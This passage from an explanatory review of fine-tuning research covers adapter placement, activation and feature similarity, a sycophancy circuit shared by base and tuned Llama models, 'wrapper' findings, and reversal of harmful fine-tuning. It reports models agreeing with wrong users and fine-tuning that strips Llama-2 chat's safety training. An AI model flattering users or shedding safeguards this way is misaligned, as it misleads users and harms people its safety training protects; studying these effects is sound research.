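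The last layers' weights change most during SFT, but those layers are not necessarily where training helps most. Zhao and colleagues put adapters in different fifths of the network and fine-tuned them on GSM8K. With OLMo 2 7B, adapters in one upper-middle fifth scored 37.5 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for adapters in all layers. With the 1-billion-parameter model, adapters in the top fifth alone scored 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all layers.

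These results call for caution because the 32-billion-parameter model's best score was 32 per cent, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's best. At least some of the runs were therefore far from getting the most out of the models. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B, which changed accuracy on MMLU by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Differences this small mainly show that the two versions are almost interchangeable on this test, although Zhao and colleagues read a pattern into them.

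They propose that SFT follows the same learning process as pre-training and differs mainly in the amount of data. In their account, the middle layers combine new information with old, and the last layers overwrite the old information. This would be consistent with the data-mix view, but they did not measure pre-training updates in the same way, so the comparison between the stages remains a hypothesis.

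#### Similar activity, different features

High similarity between a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning can hide a substantial change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on inference, school mathematics, refusals of harmful requests and calls to software tools. He compared the activity before and after at three layers using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity never fell below 0.96.

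A similarity of 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds. For two vectors of equal length, the length of the difference relative to either vector is

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.96)}=0.28$$

So the activity could have changed by more than a quarter of its size. Chopra then split the activity into separate features using sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI's researchers had used to find the toxic persona. For the model trained on inference, these features had a similarity of only 0.557 in a late layer, although the raw activity there had a similarity of 0.960. For the models trained on mathematics and refusals, the feature similarity was about 0.71.

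The autoencoders were trained on the model before this fine-tuning, so some of the drop may occur because they describe the new activity less well. A feature can also switch on or off when the activity crosses a threshold, which exaggerates small shifts. The low values therefore show that the representation changed, but they don't measure how much the model learned.

Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task. In the late layer, features for computer code made up 40 per cent of the disturbed features he examined after training on inference and 25 per cent after training on mathematics. These percentages come from lists of 10 and 20 features, and a language model assigned their labels. The Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so the study covers further SFT rather than the step from base model to assistant.

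#### A mechanism that the base model already has

Finding the same mechanism in a base model and its tuned version is more direct evidence of selection. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks for a shared mechanism behind *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It studies *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text.

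The paper compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The base model has no chat template, so it received the wrong answer as a plain statement of fact, and the tuned model received the same wording inside its template. A group of heads in the later layers had almost the same effect in both models, while another group changed more. The ten strongest heads in the first group averaged 0.118 in the base model and 0.117 in the tuned one.

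So at least part of the mechanism existed before post-training. In the base model, the same heads may help the model continue a text consistently with what the text has already stated, which is useful for predicting web pages. Post-training would then have turned this consistency into agreement with a user without building new heads. But this is one behaviour in one pair of models, and a skill such as long mathematical reasoning could develop differently.

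### Wrappers and reversal

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small networks with known abilities to avoid uncertainty about what a base model can do. They compiled some of these abilities directly into the weights and taught the networks others by training them on strings from artificial grammars. They conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, which they call a *wrapper*, on top of the underlying abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves.

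In one experiment, researchers took a network that could count how often one letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has two more b's than a's, for example, the network can count the a's as before and add 2. This gives the right answer for a string with three a's and five b's, but for one with three a's and nine b's it gives 5 instead of 9. The network looks as if it has learned to count b's, but it is still counting a's and has only gained a "wrapper" that adds 2 to the result.

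Jain and colleagues tested whether the old ability was still there after fine-tuning. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought it back. A linear classifier could still read the old answer from the network's internal activity. Training on some of the original data revived the ability within a few gradient steps. The researchers found similar revival in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

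These experiments deliberately made a shortcut available, and the wrappers appeared when the network already had a relevant ability. The results show that fine-tuning can produce convincing new behaviour from an old ability, but not what happens when the data require something the network lacks and no shortcut works. The fine-tuning also used a small learning rate, as SFT usually does, which may have helped preserve the old abilities.

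Full-size models show similar reversals. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's chat version on data known to break its safety training, and the share of responses rated most harmful rose from 0 to 96 per cent. When they added the correction they had learned earlier to the model's logits, the share fell to 8 per cent without further training, and accuracy on MMLU fell by only one point. With URIAL's fixed prompt instead, the share of most harmful responses was 93 per cent. Because the correction changes only the output, it may hide the effect of the harmful training instead of removing it from the weights.

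Easy reversal is good evidence that fine-tuning did not erase the old behaviour, since a network should need much more training to relearn a lost ability from scratch. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught the network nothing. A network can learn something new while keeping its old abilities, and further training can then suppress what it learned as easily as fine-tuning suppressed the old behaviour.
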